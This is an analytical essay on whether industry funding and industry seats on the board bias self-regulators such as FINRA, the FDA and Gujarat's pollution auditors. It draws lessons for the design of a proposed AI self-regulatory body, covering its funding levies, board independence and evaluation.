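In the control group, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, and many of these fell just below it, where they looked plausible. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to file such a reading. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, the improvement remained, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average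 of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

The trial can't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. Without the repeat readings, for example, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor at little risk, and without random assignment an auditor would still have wanted a reputation for leniency.

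In both studies, the biased examiners worked for clients who could replace them. An issuer could leave S&P, and a plant in Gujarat could hire another auditor the following year. Neither study tested a levy like FINRA's. The reformed system in Gujarat comes closer to one, since the plants could no longer choose their auditor and had no control over the auditor's pay. However, the auditors were paid from a pool of money that the researchers had raised for the study. If the plants had funded the pool themselves, they might have lobbied to keep it small. The trial is good evidence for assigning examiners and checking their work, but it doesn't show whether the industry can safely supply the money.

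These results are more worrying for some of the AI plans than for FINRA. Each developer hires its own auditor under the first phase of Google's FARO and under the companies' December pledges to the White House, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat. But a plant there risked closure if it didn't submit an audit. An AI self-regulator with compulsory fees and its own examiners would be closer to the reformed system. If payment biases judgment, that is a stronger objection to what the companies are doing now than to the FINRA model.

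### Drug companies and the FDA

Industry money also pays for work inside government. Under a 1992 law, companies generally pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply for approval of a new prescription drug, and annual fees for many of the prescription drugs they already sell. These fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends on reviewing drugs for human use. The FDA's staff are civil servants and no drug company sits on a board above them, so the FDA is an example of industry funding without industry governance.

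For a single company, the FDA's fee works much like FINRA's. The company can't make payment depend on approval, and no other agency can approve the drug for sale in the United States. The company therefore depends on the FDA far more than the FDA depends on that company's fee. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, considers the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market critical to the agency's effectiveness.

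The industry has more influence as a group. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with drug makers over what the money will pay for. These negotiations have produced speed targets, such as acting on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. The companies that pay have therefore gained a say in how long the FDA may take. Faster reviews aren't necessarily laxer, because the fees also pay for more reviewers, and patients benefit when a good drug arrives sooner. An AI self-regulator would face similar but stronger pressure, since developers would have good commercial reasons to ask for less than Hassabis's 30 days in return for their money.

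The FDA's fees are also an example of a federal agency already having one advantage of an SRO, industry funding. Thomas may still be right that Congress has never given an ordinary agency all of those advantages.

### Five payers instead of 3,200

Suppose an AI self-regulator spends $200 million a year. Thomas suggests about $1 million as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's annual pay, so 100 engineers would take half the budget, leaving the rest for computing power and everything else. If five developers split the bill equally, each pays $40 million. If fees are proportional to revenue and the largest developer earns 40% of the group's revenue, it pays $80 million, enough to cover the salaries of 80 engineers.

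FINRA has about 3,200 members, so if all paid equally, each would supply 0.03% of its income. The average member pays about $310,000 a year in regulatory fees. The largest firms pay far more, but a single brokerage paying regulatory fees at the average rate would need revenue of about $260 billion, a third of the industry's total, to supply a fifth of FINRA's operating revenue.

How much this matters depends on whether developers can leave. In a voluntary scheme, if the developer paying $80 million left, the other four would have to raise their contributions by two-thirds or accept a much smaller regulator. If the law compelled payment, the developer couldn't threaten to leave, and its large share would matter mainly because it would give the regulator a reason to care about the developer's prosperity.

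Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that supervised savings banks, relied on fees from those banks. Washington Mutual, the largest of them, supplied 12–15% of its budget, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010), delivered at a Senate hearing on the bank's collapse. If five AI developers funded a regulator equally, each would supply a larger share, 20%.

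The agency's examiners repeatedly criticized Washington Mutual's lending from 2004 onwards, but the agency took no enforcement action on those criticisms until 2008, the year the bank failed. In 2007 its director described the bank's chief executive to his staff as "my largest constituent". The agency also kept another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, from examining the bank's loan files. According to a Senate staff report described in InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*, the agency had recognized major problems as early as 2002 but relied on the bank to fix them voluntarily.

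Levin said only that Washington Mutual's fees "may" be part of the explanation. He also pointed to an examiner who wrote that it was hard to justify doing more than nagging while the bank's losses were still small, and to agency managers who thought a profitable bank could continue its risky lending. The case illustrates what deference to a large payer would look like, without establishing that the fees caused it.

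Agarwal and colleagues tested explanations for leniency across many more banks. They compared federal and state supervisors, who by law take turns examining the same state-chartered banks at fixed intervals, so neither group could end up with the healthier banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. They traced the states' leniency to concern for the local economy, especially when unemployment was high, and to a shortage of money and skilled staff. They found no support for corruption, in which they included the prospect of jobs in the industry.

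If Congress banned AI developers from funding their regulator and didn't replace the money, the regulator might become lenient for lack of resources, as the states did.

A small number of payers also makes the regulator's income less stable. When FINRA expels a brokerage, other members can absorb its customers. If an AI regulator blocked one model, that model's customers might likewise move to a rival that also paid fees. But if fees depended on revenue and all the developers slowed down together, as Hassabis envisages in an emergency, the regulator's income could fall just when it had the most work.

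FINRA has a reserve of about $2.3 billion, more than a year's spending, to carry it through bad years. The money originally came from selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. A new AI self-regulator would have nothing comparable to sell. To give it a reserve, Congress could require developers to pay a year or two of fees in advance, which would also weaken any developer's threat to withhold its next payment.

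### Taxing computing power

Under Thomas's levy, computing providers would pass the cost on to all their customers, including people who run foreign or openly published models on American machines. The self-regulator would set its own budget with the supervisor's approval, and Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing.

The lower limit on funding is the most useful part of the plan, because it would stop the industry from underfunding the regulator through its board seats or by lobbying the supervisor. The limit doesn't depend on who pays, however, so Congress could apply the same one to a levy on developers.

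A minimum set as a percentage of spending also falls when spending falls. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on computing and the levy must be between 0.05% and 0.15% of that. It would raise between $100 million and $300 million. If spending then fell by half, the guaranteed minimum would drop to $50 million, even though the models already in use would be just as dangerous as before. A minimum set in dollars would protect the regulator better.

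The levy would dilute each developer's leverage, as Thomas hopes, if computing providers were numerous and independent of the developers. But Google is both a frontier developer and one of the largest sellers of cloud computing, so it would pay part of the levy directly. Congress would have to decide how to charge a developer that trains models in its own data centres. Such a developer would escape much of the levy if it covered only sales to outside customers, but if it also covered internal use, the largest developers could again be among the largest payers.

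A developer that rents its computers would still bear the levy through higher prices, but it would have no payment to the regulator that it could threaten to withhold. A conflict of interest depends more on who controls the payment than on who bears the cost. The levy would therefore reduce the conflict most for developers that rent their computing power and least for those that own it.

### Keeping developers' money away from the standards

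Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts and fund them separately. Neutral funders outside the industry would pay for safety specifications, the documents that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, so that no AI company's money influences them. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would evaluate the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, for example, pairing the RAND Corporation, which has experience with classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which knows civil rights.

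The rule on specifications is probably affordable. Writing standards takes expert staff but far less computing power than testing every frontier model, so a modest grant from Congress or a foundation could cover the cost. The rule would also protect a stage where a small change could have a large effect. Moving the threshold on a biological risk test, for instance, would affect every later model, whereas a lenient examiner might affect only one.

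The separation is incomplete. A specification might require a model to refuse dangerous requests for help in biology, but someone has to choose the requests, decide how hard to press the model and settle what counts as a refusal. Whoever builds the testing tools will make many of those choices, because the science of frontier testing is too unsettled for the specifications to fix every detail in advance. If developers paid for the tools and lent the engineers who built them, they could still influence what "tested" meant in practice.

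S&P's analysts and Gujarat's auditors were also judging particular cases rather than writing standards. Neutral limits set by someone else did not stop the auditors from misreporting emissions. The corresponding work in AI is evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues want independent institutions to do it, but they don't bar industry from funding those institutions, although they do bar industry funding for the specifications.

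The proposal does call for developers to commit funding for several years and to tie it to model access, including access to models they use only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw its money or its models. During that term, the voluntary payments would have much of the security of a levy. The pressure would return when the agreement came up for renewal, as it does at the FDA every five years. An evaluator that had recently failed a developer's model would then have to ask that developer for another term.

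The two remedies could be combined, with a computing levy funding evaluation and public money funding the specifications. The levy could not fund both under the rule Nguyen and colleagues propose, because Google would pay part of it. Congress would therefore have to fund the specifications or find a donor with no stake in the AI companies.

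## Who sits on the board

Firms can also influence a regulator by helping to run it. The best-documented case of this harming investors dates from the early 1990s, when brokerages belonged to the NASD, FINRA's predecessor. The NASD also owned and ran the Nasdaq stock market.

### The Nasdaq case of 1996

On Nasdaq, dealers known as market makers posted a price at which they would buy each stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. They earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. If other dealers were buying a stock at $20 and selling it at $20¼, a dealer who offered it at $20⅛ could take their customers. Competition should therefore have produced many prices ending in odd eighths, such as ⅛ or ⅜.

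In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found virtually no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of them, including Apple. Quotes for similar stocks on the New York Stock Exchange used all the eighths. If dealers quote only even eighths, the spread can't fall below a quarter of a dollar, so an investor who buys 1,000 shares and sells them at the same quotes loses at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Trading volume and the other usual influences on spreads didn't explain the pattern, and Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

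Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a second paper, with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz showed that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths on the 27th, and that the spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. Nothing about the companies had changed overnight, so the dealers could presumably have afforded narrower spreads all along.

The SEC's staff spent more than 18 months investigating the dealers and the NASD. According to an appendix to the SEC's report, they reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and took testimony from dozens of people, including NASD officials and committee members. The SEC (1996) set out its conclusions about the NASD in an order of 8 August (Release 34-37538). By 1990, four years before the professors' paper, the NASD had information pointing to the even-eighths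 convention and evidence that some dealers retaliated against others who offered better prices. It didn't use its surveillance and enforcement staff to find out whether dealers were breaking the rules. It also failed to make dealers trade at the prices they quoted, or report their trades accurately and on time.

The order calls these failures "attributable, in part, to the undue influence of Nasdaq market makers" in the NASD's regulatory processes. It also found that the NASD had treated some applicants for membership unfairly by holding them to criteria that weren't in its rules, taking too long over their applications and improperly restricting their business. So the NASD was lax with established dealers and unfair to some newcomers, as a regulator under its members' influence might well be.

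The NASD accepted the order without admitting or denying these findings, and the words "in part" allow for other causes. The case is still much stronger evidence than Kahn's four examples, because the investigators could see how the NASD made its decisions instead of inferring influence from weak results. The order doesn't mention fees, but it supports the objection to a FINRA-style regulator by showing what members can do when they take part in regulation, regardless of what they pay.

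The SEC censured the NASD but did not fine it, because the NASD had committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more staff. The NASD also agreed to 14 undertakings, most of them due within a year:

- **Governance (three undertakings).** Public and non-industry members would fill at least half the seats on the board, on the boards of its regulatory subsidiaries and on six committees. An internal audit staff would report to a committee with a public and non-industry majority and a public chair. An outside consultant would report on progress for three years.
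- **Staff and discipline (three).** A separate subsidiary would handle day-to-day regulation. Professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary cases. The staff alone would decide whom to investigate and prosecute, and which firms to admit.
- **Access (one).** The NASD would apply uniform standards to firms that wanted to join or to become market makers.
- **Surveillance (four).** The NASD would build an audit trail that followed each order from receipt to execution. It would also improve its monitoring of order handling and trade reporting, and settle complaints about dishonoured quotes during the trading day.
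- **Competition (three).** The NASD would propose an explicit ban on coordinating quotes and on retaliation, and act against pricing conventions. It would also rewrite or repeal a limit on spreads that had discouraged dealers from narrowing theirs.

The board requirement was therefore one of many remedies, and it required only that public and "non-industry" members together make up at least half the board. The undertaking on staff may have mattered more, because it barred committees of member firms from any say in whether to start a disciplinary case, which removed the members' most direct means of protecting one another. Since the SEC imposed all 14 undertakings together, nobody can tell how much the extra public seats contributed. The case is good evidence that members can skew a regulator they help run in their favor, but weaker evidence that a public majority on the board will stop them.

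### How FINRA chooses its governors

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 members. Ten seats go to the industry, one to the chief executive, and the rest to the public. FINRA has designated 12 public seats, for a total of 23.

| Seats | Number | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms (up to 150 registered people) | 3 | Small firms, by election |
| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms, by election |
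| Large firms (500 or more) | 3 | Large firms, by election |
| Other industry seats | 3 | The board, by appointment |
| Public governors | 12 | The board, by appointment |
| Chief executive | 1 | Whoever holds the job |

The three other industry seats go to a member of an exchange's trading floor, someone from an independent dealer or an insurance company's affiliate, and someone from an investment company's affiliate. Elected and appointed governors serve three-year terms and generally can't serve more than two in a row.

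A firm votes only for governors in its own size category. In April 2026 FINRA had 156 large member firms and 2,847 small ones, so a large firm's vote counted about 18 times as much as a small firm's. That may be fair, since large firms employ far more brokers, but it also means the industry seats don't represent a single interest. A rule that a large bank can follow with its existing staff might ruin a firm of ten people.

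A nominating committee recommends candidates for all the appointed seats and may also nominate candidates for the elected ones. Anyone else who wants an elected seat needs signatures from 3% of the firms in that seat's size category, which in 2026 meant five large firms or 86 small ones.

The board, including its industry governors, picks the public governors. Neither the SEC nor any group of investors appoints them. If the board decides by simple majority, the 12 public governors have enough votes to choose their own successors without industry votes. They could in principle stay independent of the brokerages indefinitely, but nobody outside FINRA could replace them if they didn't.

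A board with a public majority can also have a chair from the industry. Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the large brokerage Raymond James Financial, has chaired FINRA's board since 2025. FINRA (2026) announced in July that member firms had re-elected him as a governor.

According to Thomas's summary of FINRA's definition, an industry governor must have a current or recent association with a member firm. "Recent" implies that a former broker with no remaining material tie can eventually qualify as a public governor. Such a person may know better than any professor how brokerages hide misconduct, but may also share the brokerages' view of what counts as misconduct.

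Some critics think the industry has too much power even with a public majority. Andrew Stoltmann and Benjamin Edwards argue in *FINRA Governance Review* that FINRA's structure lets the industry exert "substantial control" over its operations. Edwards is a law professor, and Stoltmann was then president of PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokerages. PIABA's members earn their living by suing FINRA's members, so they have a secondary interest of their own. In 2026 testimony that Mondo Visione reported, PIABA complained that FINRA's arbitration forum favours the industry and again raised concerns about the board's independence.

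Nguyen and colleagues use the term "composition drift" for the worry that governors who were independent when they joined will develop ties to the industry. Suppose a retired judge becomes a public governor. In her third year, she joins the board of a software company that sells compliance systems to brokerages. In her fifth, a large brokerage tells her it would like her as a director after she leaves FINRA. She still officially counts as a public governor, and she may vote as she did before. But if several of her colleagues have similar prospects, a 12-to-10 public majority is a poor measure of how many governors are free of the industry.

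Under a rule described in a second *Election Notice* from FINRA (2026), a governor's term ends at once if most of the other governors decide that the governor no longer fits the seat's category and that keeping him or her would break the rules on the board's composition. The rule could apply to the judge's work for the software company if her colleagues considered that relationship material. It probably wouldn't cover the hint of a future job, because she has no business relationship with the brokerage yet. Governors may also be reluctant to expel someone they have worked with for years. Nguyen and colleagues report the concern without naming any governor who has drifted, so it is a plausible risk but not an established fault of FINRA's board.

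### FINRA's request for an industry majority

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board and give industry governors one or two more seats than public governors, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The SEC published notice of the proposal on 10 November. The proposal is probably SR-FINRA-2026-024, which FINRA's *Rule Filings* lists as a proposal to amend its by-laws and certificate of incorporation.

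The new board would have 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive. A 13-member board with two more industry governors than public ones would have seven and five, and a 20-member board with one more would have ten and nine. Public governors would therefore hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the seats divided between the two groups, compared with about 55% today. Industry governors could also form the majority on the executive, finance, nominations and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six.

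These small differences would change who can win a vote. Today the 12 public governors can outvote the ten industry governors even if the chief executive sides with the industry. On a board of seven industry governors, five public governors and a chief executive, the industry governors could win any simple majority vote by themselves. If they outnumbered the public governors by only one, the chief executive could at most produce a tie by siding with the public governors. The industry governors won't always agree, but they might on questions where all brokerages have the same interest, such as the total cost of regulation.

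FINRA expects a smaller board to work more efficiently, draw better on the industry's expertise and include firms of more sizes and business models. The first claim is plausible, since 23 people is a lot for a board. The other two benefits don't require an industry majority. FINRA already has ten industry governors to supply expertise, and under the proposed numbers it could never have more than ten. To include a wider range of firms, FINRA will have to change how it divides the industry's seats, which it could do while keeping the public majority.

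FINRA also argues that circumstances have changed since 1996, and its best evidence is the sale of Nasdaq, completed in 2006. The NASD had regulated dealers while owning the market that depended on them, and FINRA no longer has a market to protect. But the 1996 order required the NASD to insulate its staff from "the commercial interests of its members and the Nasdaq market", two separate interests. The SEC's accompanying report also discusses the market makers' influence and the NASD's corporate goals under separate headings. The sale removed FINRA's stake in the market but not the brokerages' interest in lenient regulation, and the brokerages would gain the majority.

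FINRA has other safeguards. Professional staff control enforcement decisions, its members take no part in judging cases, and internal auditors and the SEC check its work. These safeguards protect against the kind of favouritism the SEC found, and they would survive the change. But they protect individual cases more than the decisions that affect every case. The board approves rules and fees and decides how to spend the money from fines. An industry majority could vote for a smaller enforcement department without interfering in any particular investigation. The 14 undertakings also included professional hearing officers and an independent staff, so in 1996 the SEC evidently thought that FINRA's predecessor needed those protections as well as the public seats.

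Bureaucracy Times objects that FINRA wants to weaken a protection that the SEC introduced after documented failures of self-regulation. That is a reason to ask for good evidence before changing it, but FINRA could still be right that the public majority now adds little. The nominating committee is a more specific danger. If industry governors had the majority on both that committee and the board, they could choose the public governors too, and could favor agreeable candidates without corrupting anyone. Longer service would also allow three more years of composition drift.

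FINRA needs the SEC to approve its new by-laws. It also needs relief from the 1996 undertaking on board and committee seats, because every version of the proposed board would have fewer public governors than industry ones, and it is applying for that separately. Both decisions were still pending when Bureaucracy Times reported on them on 23 November. The SEC normally has 45 days after a notice appears in the Federal Register to approve a proposal, reject it or open proceedings, and it can extend that to 90, so a first decision could come around the end of December or be put off until February.

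When Thomas argued in July for an independent majority, he could cite FINRA's 12 public seats and 10 industry seats as a precedent. If the SEC agrees to the change, an AI self-regulator could follow FINRA's model and still give developers control of its board.

### Hassabis's mixed board

Hassabis promised an independent majority for his Standards Body, but he has not said who would choose that majority or what would count as independent, both of which matter more than the size of the majority.

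Suppose the board has 11 members, drawn from the groups he named: four from the developers, three technical experts, two from the open-source community and two from government. The nominally independent members outnumber the industry members by seven to four. But suppose that one expert owns shares in a developer, another runs a university laboratory that uses computing power donated by a developer, and one of the open-source members works for a company that publishes its models. Seven of the 11 members then have a financial tie to a company with an interest in the rules. Nobody has broken a promise, because nobody told the board which ties would disqualify a member.

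Even the Turing Award winners he has in mind might have such ties. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award for 2018, worked for Google until 2023. He has since become one of the best-known critics of the industry's approach to safety, so a past job doesn't necessarily determine someone's views. Still, it would be hard to find many people who understand frontier models and have never taken a developer's money. A definition of independence as strict as a judge's rules on shareholdings might leave too few candidates, while a loose one would make the independent majority meaningless. A workable compromise would be to ban current income from developers and shares in them, require a waiting period after any job with a developer, and publish every remaining tie.

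The open-source members could stop the largest developers from writing rules that only large developers can afford. But they also have a strong interest in the rules for openly published models, even if no company pays for their work, so on that subject they are closer to industry governors than to public ones. Hassabis's mix would usefully bring more views to the board, but it wouldn't by itself give the public more votes.

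### Thomas's two majorities

In Thomas's much more specific design, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years, and only the board could remove a governor. He intends this to protect the regulator from politicians as well as from the industry, since presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He also disagrees with Hassabis about whom to appoint. The technical staff would draft the rules, so the governors would need judgment, political sense and experience of adversarial oversight. Thomas thinks they should be more like activist investors than eminent academics.

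Thomas would fill the independent seats in three steps. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate. The candidate then needs the support of most of the industry governors and, separately, most of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor can then veto the candidate, but the appointment doesn't need its confirmation. Thomas considers this the most reliable way to find independent governors whom the industry respects.

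Thomas's industry governors would be a smaller share of the board than FINRA's, but they would have more power over who joins it because they could veto new independent governors. On a board of five industry governors and seven independents, any three industry governors could block a retiring independent's successor, even if all the other independents supported that person. At FINRA today, assuming that simple majorities decide, the industry governors can't do this, because the public governors have enough votes to appoint someone over their objections.

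Thomas's industry governors could keep out the person they feared most, but they couldn't install the person they wanted, because the independents could reject any candidate and would control the nominating committee. Under FINRA's proposal, an industry majority could appoint public governors without any votes from the public governors.

The veto would probably work mainly by keeping some candidates from being nominated. A nominating committee that knows the industry governors will reject a former prosecutor has little reason to propose her. It will look for someone both sides can tolerate, which may exclude the people most willing to do the board's job of blocking dangerous models. Rivalry among developers offers some protection, since a company that expects to pass a test may welcome a governor who would fail its competitors. It would do less to protect a candidate who wanted stricter tests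 for everyone.

Delay could do more damage than a veto. Thomas doesn't say what happens if the two groups can't agree. If seats stay empty, deadlock benefits the industry governors, because developers would go on electing them without the independents' approval. On the same board of 12, two vacancies would reduce the independents from seven to five and end their majority. A third would give the industry governors a majority of five to four.

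Congress could fix this fairly easily. It could let an independent governor stay until a successor takes over, as FINRA's elected governors do, or let the supervisor fill any seat that has been empty for, say, 90 days. The second rule would make the industry governors negotiate, because they might like the supervisor's choice even less. But it would also give a president who controls the supervisor a reason to encourage deadlock, so the first rule looks safer. Congress could also replace the veto with a limited number of strikes, as in many arbitrations, where each side can strike a few names from a list but can't reject the whole list. With two strikes for each vacancy, industry governors could exclude someone they considered hopelessly biased but would have to accept one of the remaining candidates.

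Reappointment needs a rule too. If an independent governor could serve a second term only with the support of most industry governors, she would have a reason to avoid offending them in her first. Limiting governors to a single long term would remove that pressure, although they could still hope for jobs with developers afterwards. It would also bring in new governors regularly, which would help against composition drift.

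The first group of independent governors would matter most, because they would help choose everyone who followed. Thomas proposes that Congress either name them in the statute or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. Developers could influence the choice either way, but naming the governors in the statute would at least make the names public before legislators vote on them.

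The 1996 case also suggests that the makeup of committees matters, not just that of the board. The SEC extended its requirement for public and non-industry members to six NASD committees, because much of the work was done there. Thomas wants member companies to lend engineers to the technical committees that would draft an AI self-regulator's rules. He would keep those committees separate from the enforcement staff, much as the SEC separated the NASD's member committees from decisions on discipline. But a committee that sets the passing mark on a test can set it low enough that a developer never faces enforcement. An independent board could reject a lenient draft only if it recognized the leniency. To do that, governors chosen for their political judgment would need technical advisers who didn't work for the developers.

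## Whether FINRA has gone easy on its members

Kahn's second premise is that FINRA has been lenient because its members influence it. Kahn supports this with four examples: Senator Warren's criticism, the whistleblowers' complaints, Brad Bennett's remark about fines, and SLCG's count of "restricted" firms. SLCG's count is the easiest to check because FINRA has since published decisions that show how it applies the label.

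### The restricted-firm rule

FINRA wrote Rule 4111 for brokerages with much more misconduct on record than others of their size. Every year it takes stock of each member as of 1 June and counts six things:

- Cases decided or settled against the firm's brokers in the past five years, including customer settlements of $15,000 or more.
- Cases and investigations still pending against its brokers.
- Brokers' dismissals from earlier firms, and reviews of their conduct there.
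- Cases decided against the firm itself.
- Cases pending against the firm itself.
- Brokers who recently worked for a firm that FINRA expelled.

FINRA divides each count by the number of people registered with the firm during the past year and compares the result with a threshold for firms of that size. A firm qualifies for further review if it reaches at least two of the six thresholds. At least one of those must concern decided cases or expelled firms, so pending allegations alone can't trigger the rule.

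A hearing officer's decision in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026) shows the calculation for a small New York brokerage with ten registered people. Its two founders had one arbitration award and two settlements against them, which gave a score of 0.30, above the threshold of 0.20. Four of its people were under investigation, which gave a score of 0.40, above the threshold of 0.10.

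Before restricting a firm that qualifies, FINRA considers whether the events give a misleading picture of the firm. A firm that has qualified for the first time can then dismiss enough brokers to get back under the thresholds. Otherwise FINRA calculates a deposit and hears the firm's objections. A restricted firm has to lock up the deposit in an account under FINRA's *4111. Restricted Firm Obligations* and may face limits on its business. Its restricted status also appears on BrokerCheck, the public database where investors can look up brokers.

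For Reid & Rudiger, the staff set the lowest possible deposit at 5% of average quarterly pay ($23,348) and the highest at 10% of average quarterly revenue ($75,667). They scored the firm 8 on a scale from 3 to 9 for its brokers' records, its supervision and its recent examinations, which put the deposit five-sixths of the way up the range, at $66,947. They doubled that because customers had $6.1 million of claims pending and the firm had only about $334,000 of spare capital, then rounded down to $133,000, about 2% of the claims. FINRA wants the deposit to be large enough to change a firm's behavior without closing the firm, so it works as a warning rather than as a fund to compensate customers.

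SLCG Economic Consulting searched FINRA's BrokerCheck for restricted firms in early 2024 and found none among nearly 3,400 active members, according to Rozen (2024) in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*. Rozen also noted that SLCG often provides expert witnesses for investors who sue brokerages, though SLCG's *Our Research* page lists banks and brokerages among its clients too. SLCG has some interest in showing that FINRA misses bad firms, but anyone could repeat its search.

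The timing is a bigger problem. FINRA began publishing the labels in June 2023, nine months before Rozen's article appeared. Reid & Rudiger's designation took nearly nine months from the evaluation date. If the 2023 round moved at the same pace, its first labels could have appeared only about five weeks before the article. But the 2022 round should have been over by then, and lawyers on both sides told Rozen they knew of no restricted firm.

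SLCG's estimate that at least 13 firms deserved the label is reasonable, since FINRA's own 2019 data suggested that 1.3% of members, or roughly 45 firms, would reach the thresholds. Some of SLCG's 13 may have reformed or dismissed brokers, and FINRA may have excused others. FINRA wouldn't tell Rozen whether it had restricted anyone, only that the evaluation was still going on, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the rule was working or being neglected.

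An empty list could mean that the rule worked. The SEC described the rule as an incentive for firms to change their behavior to avoid the label, and Rozen reported that firms had fired brokers with bad records for this reason. But a fired broker can behave the same way at another firm.

Spartan Capital, a brokerage with 110 registered people, used the one-time exit in an earlier year and qualified again in 2025. FINRA restricted it in February 2026 and demanded a deposit of $1.851 million. In July, a hearing officer sent the case back in *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (FINRA, 2026). FINRA's software had first used the wrong financial quarters and produced a deposit of $1.135 million, which FINRA then raised by 63% without telling the firm why. Much of the method for setting the deposit wasn't in the rule. It was also unclear whether anyone had considered Spartan's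 $4 million of insurance. The hearing officer didn't clear the firm. In November, FINRA imposed $3.18 million in penalties on it and suspended its owner for two years, according to *FINRA penalizes Spartan Capital $3.18 million* (Kelly, 2026).

FINRA does restrict firms now, but not always in time to help. Reid & Rudiger stopped operating ten weeks after its designation and was "already dead in the water" when FINRA expelled it in June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (2026). FINRA found that the firm and its founders had traded excessively in 20 customer accounts over six years. A release on Business Wire puts the customers' commissions and trading costs at about $2 million and their losses at about $2.7 million.

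The rule flagged a firm that FINRA had already been investigating since 2020. The three payments to customers dated from 2021 and 2023, but they counted toward only one threshold. The firm reached the second after August 2024, when FINRA notified four of the firm's people that it planned to recommend charges.

The rule is also a poor test of how FINRA treats the largest firms. The thresholds fall as firms get bigger, but at a firm with 10,000 brokers it would still take 1,000 decided cases in five years to reach the 0.10 threshold for brokers' records, so a bank with misconduct at only one branch would fall far short.

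### Whether it pays to break the rules

Bennett ran FINRA's enforcement department for about six years. He knew its cases better than any outside critic, though he also shared responsibility for the fines it imposed. Kahn quotes his claim that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay fines than to comply. That claim is easiest to judge with an example.

Suppose a large brokerage saves $4 million a year by employing too few supervisors, and FINRA has a 20% chance of catching it in any year. On average, the firm will have saved $20 million by the time it is caught, so a $10 million fine leaves it $10 million ahead. To make the violation unprofitable, the fine has to exceed the yearly saving divided by the yearly chance of being caught, which here is $20 million. A $10 million fine would be enough if FINRA caught firms more than twice as often.

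A small brokerage that saves $100,000 a year would need a fine of only $500,000 at the same odds. A fine that ruins a small firm can therefore still leave a large one better off for breaking the rule. The fine needed is higher if misconduct also brings in extra revenue, and lower if the firm must repay customers and loses business. Employees also don't always share their firm's interests. A supervisor who could be barred from the industry may insist on obeying a rule that the firm would profit from breaking.

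FINRA's fines in 2025 came to about one cent per $100 of its members' revenue, compared with 13 cents for regulatory fees. That ratio doesn't show whether FINRA is lenient, since an industry that broke no rules would pay no fines. Some fines have been large. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to then and about 6% of the company's revenue the previous year. At a 20% chance of detection, a fine that size would outweigh a saving of up to $11.4 million a year from breaking the rules. In 2022 FINRA revised its sanction guidelines to set separate ranges for small and larger firms, and removed the upper limit on fines against larger firms for some of the most serious violations.

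The missing number is the chance of being caught, which nobody can observe directly because undetected violations leave no record. Bennett's claim is plausible, and the arithmetic explains why it would apply mainly to large firms, but the claim is still an experienced insider's judgment rather than a measurement.

### Brokers who stay in business

Senator Warren has pressed her complaint since at least 2016, when she and a Republican senator, Tom Cotton, wrote to FINRA about repeat offenders. Their evidence was an early version of *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, which the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru published in 2019.

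"The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" uses the employment and disciplinary records of every financial adviser registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It counts advisers as having a misconduct record if, for example, a customer won an award or settlement, a regulator ruled against them, or an employer dismissed them over allegations. About 7% had such a record, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already had worse records.

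FINRA's economists Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin had reached a much lower figure, 1.3%. SLCG Economic Consulting's *How Widespread and Predictable is Stock Broker Misconduct?* attributes the gap mainly to which brokers each study counted. Qureshi and Sokobin left out 85% of brokers, including those most likely to have committed misconduct, and counted only awards and settlements above a certain size. Their figure measures something narrower and is weak evidence against the findings of Egan and his colleagues.

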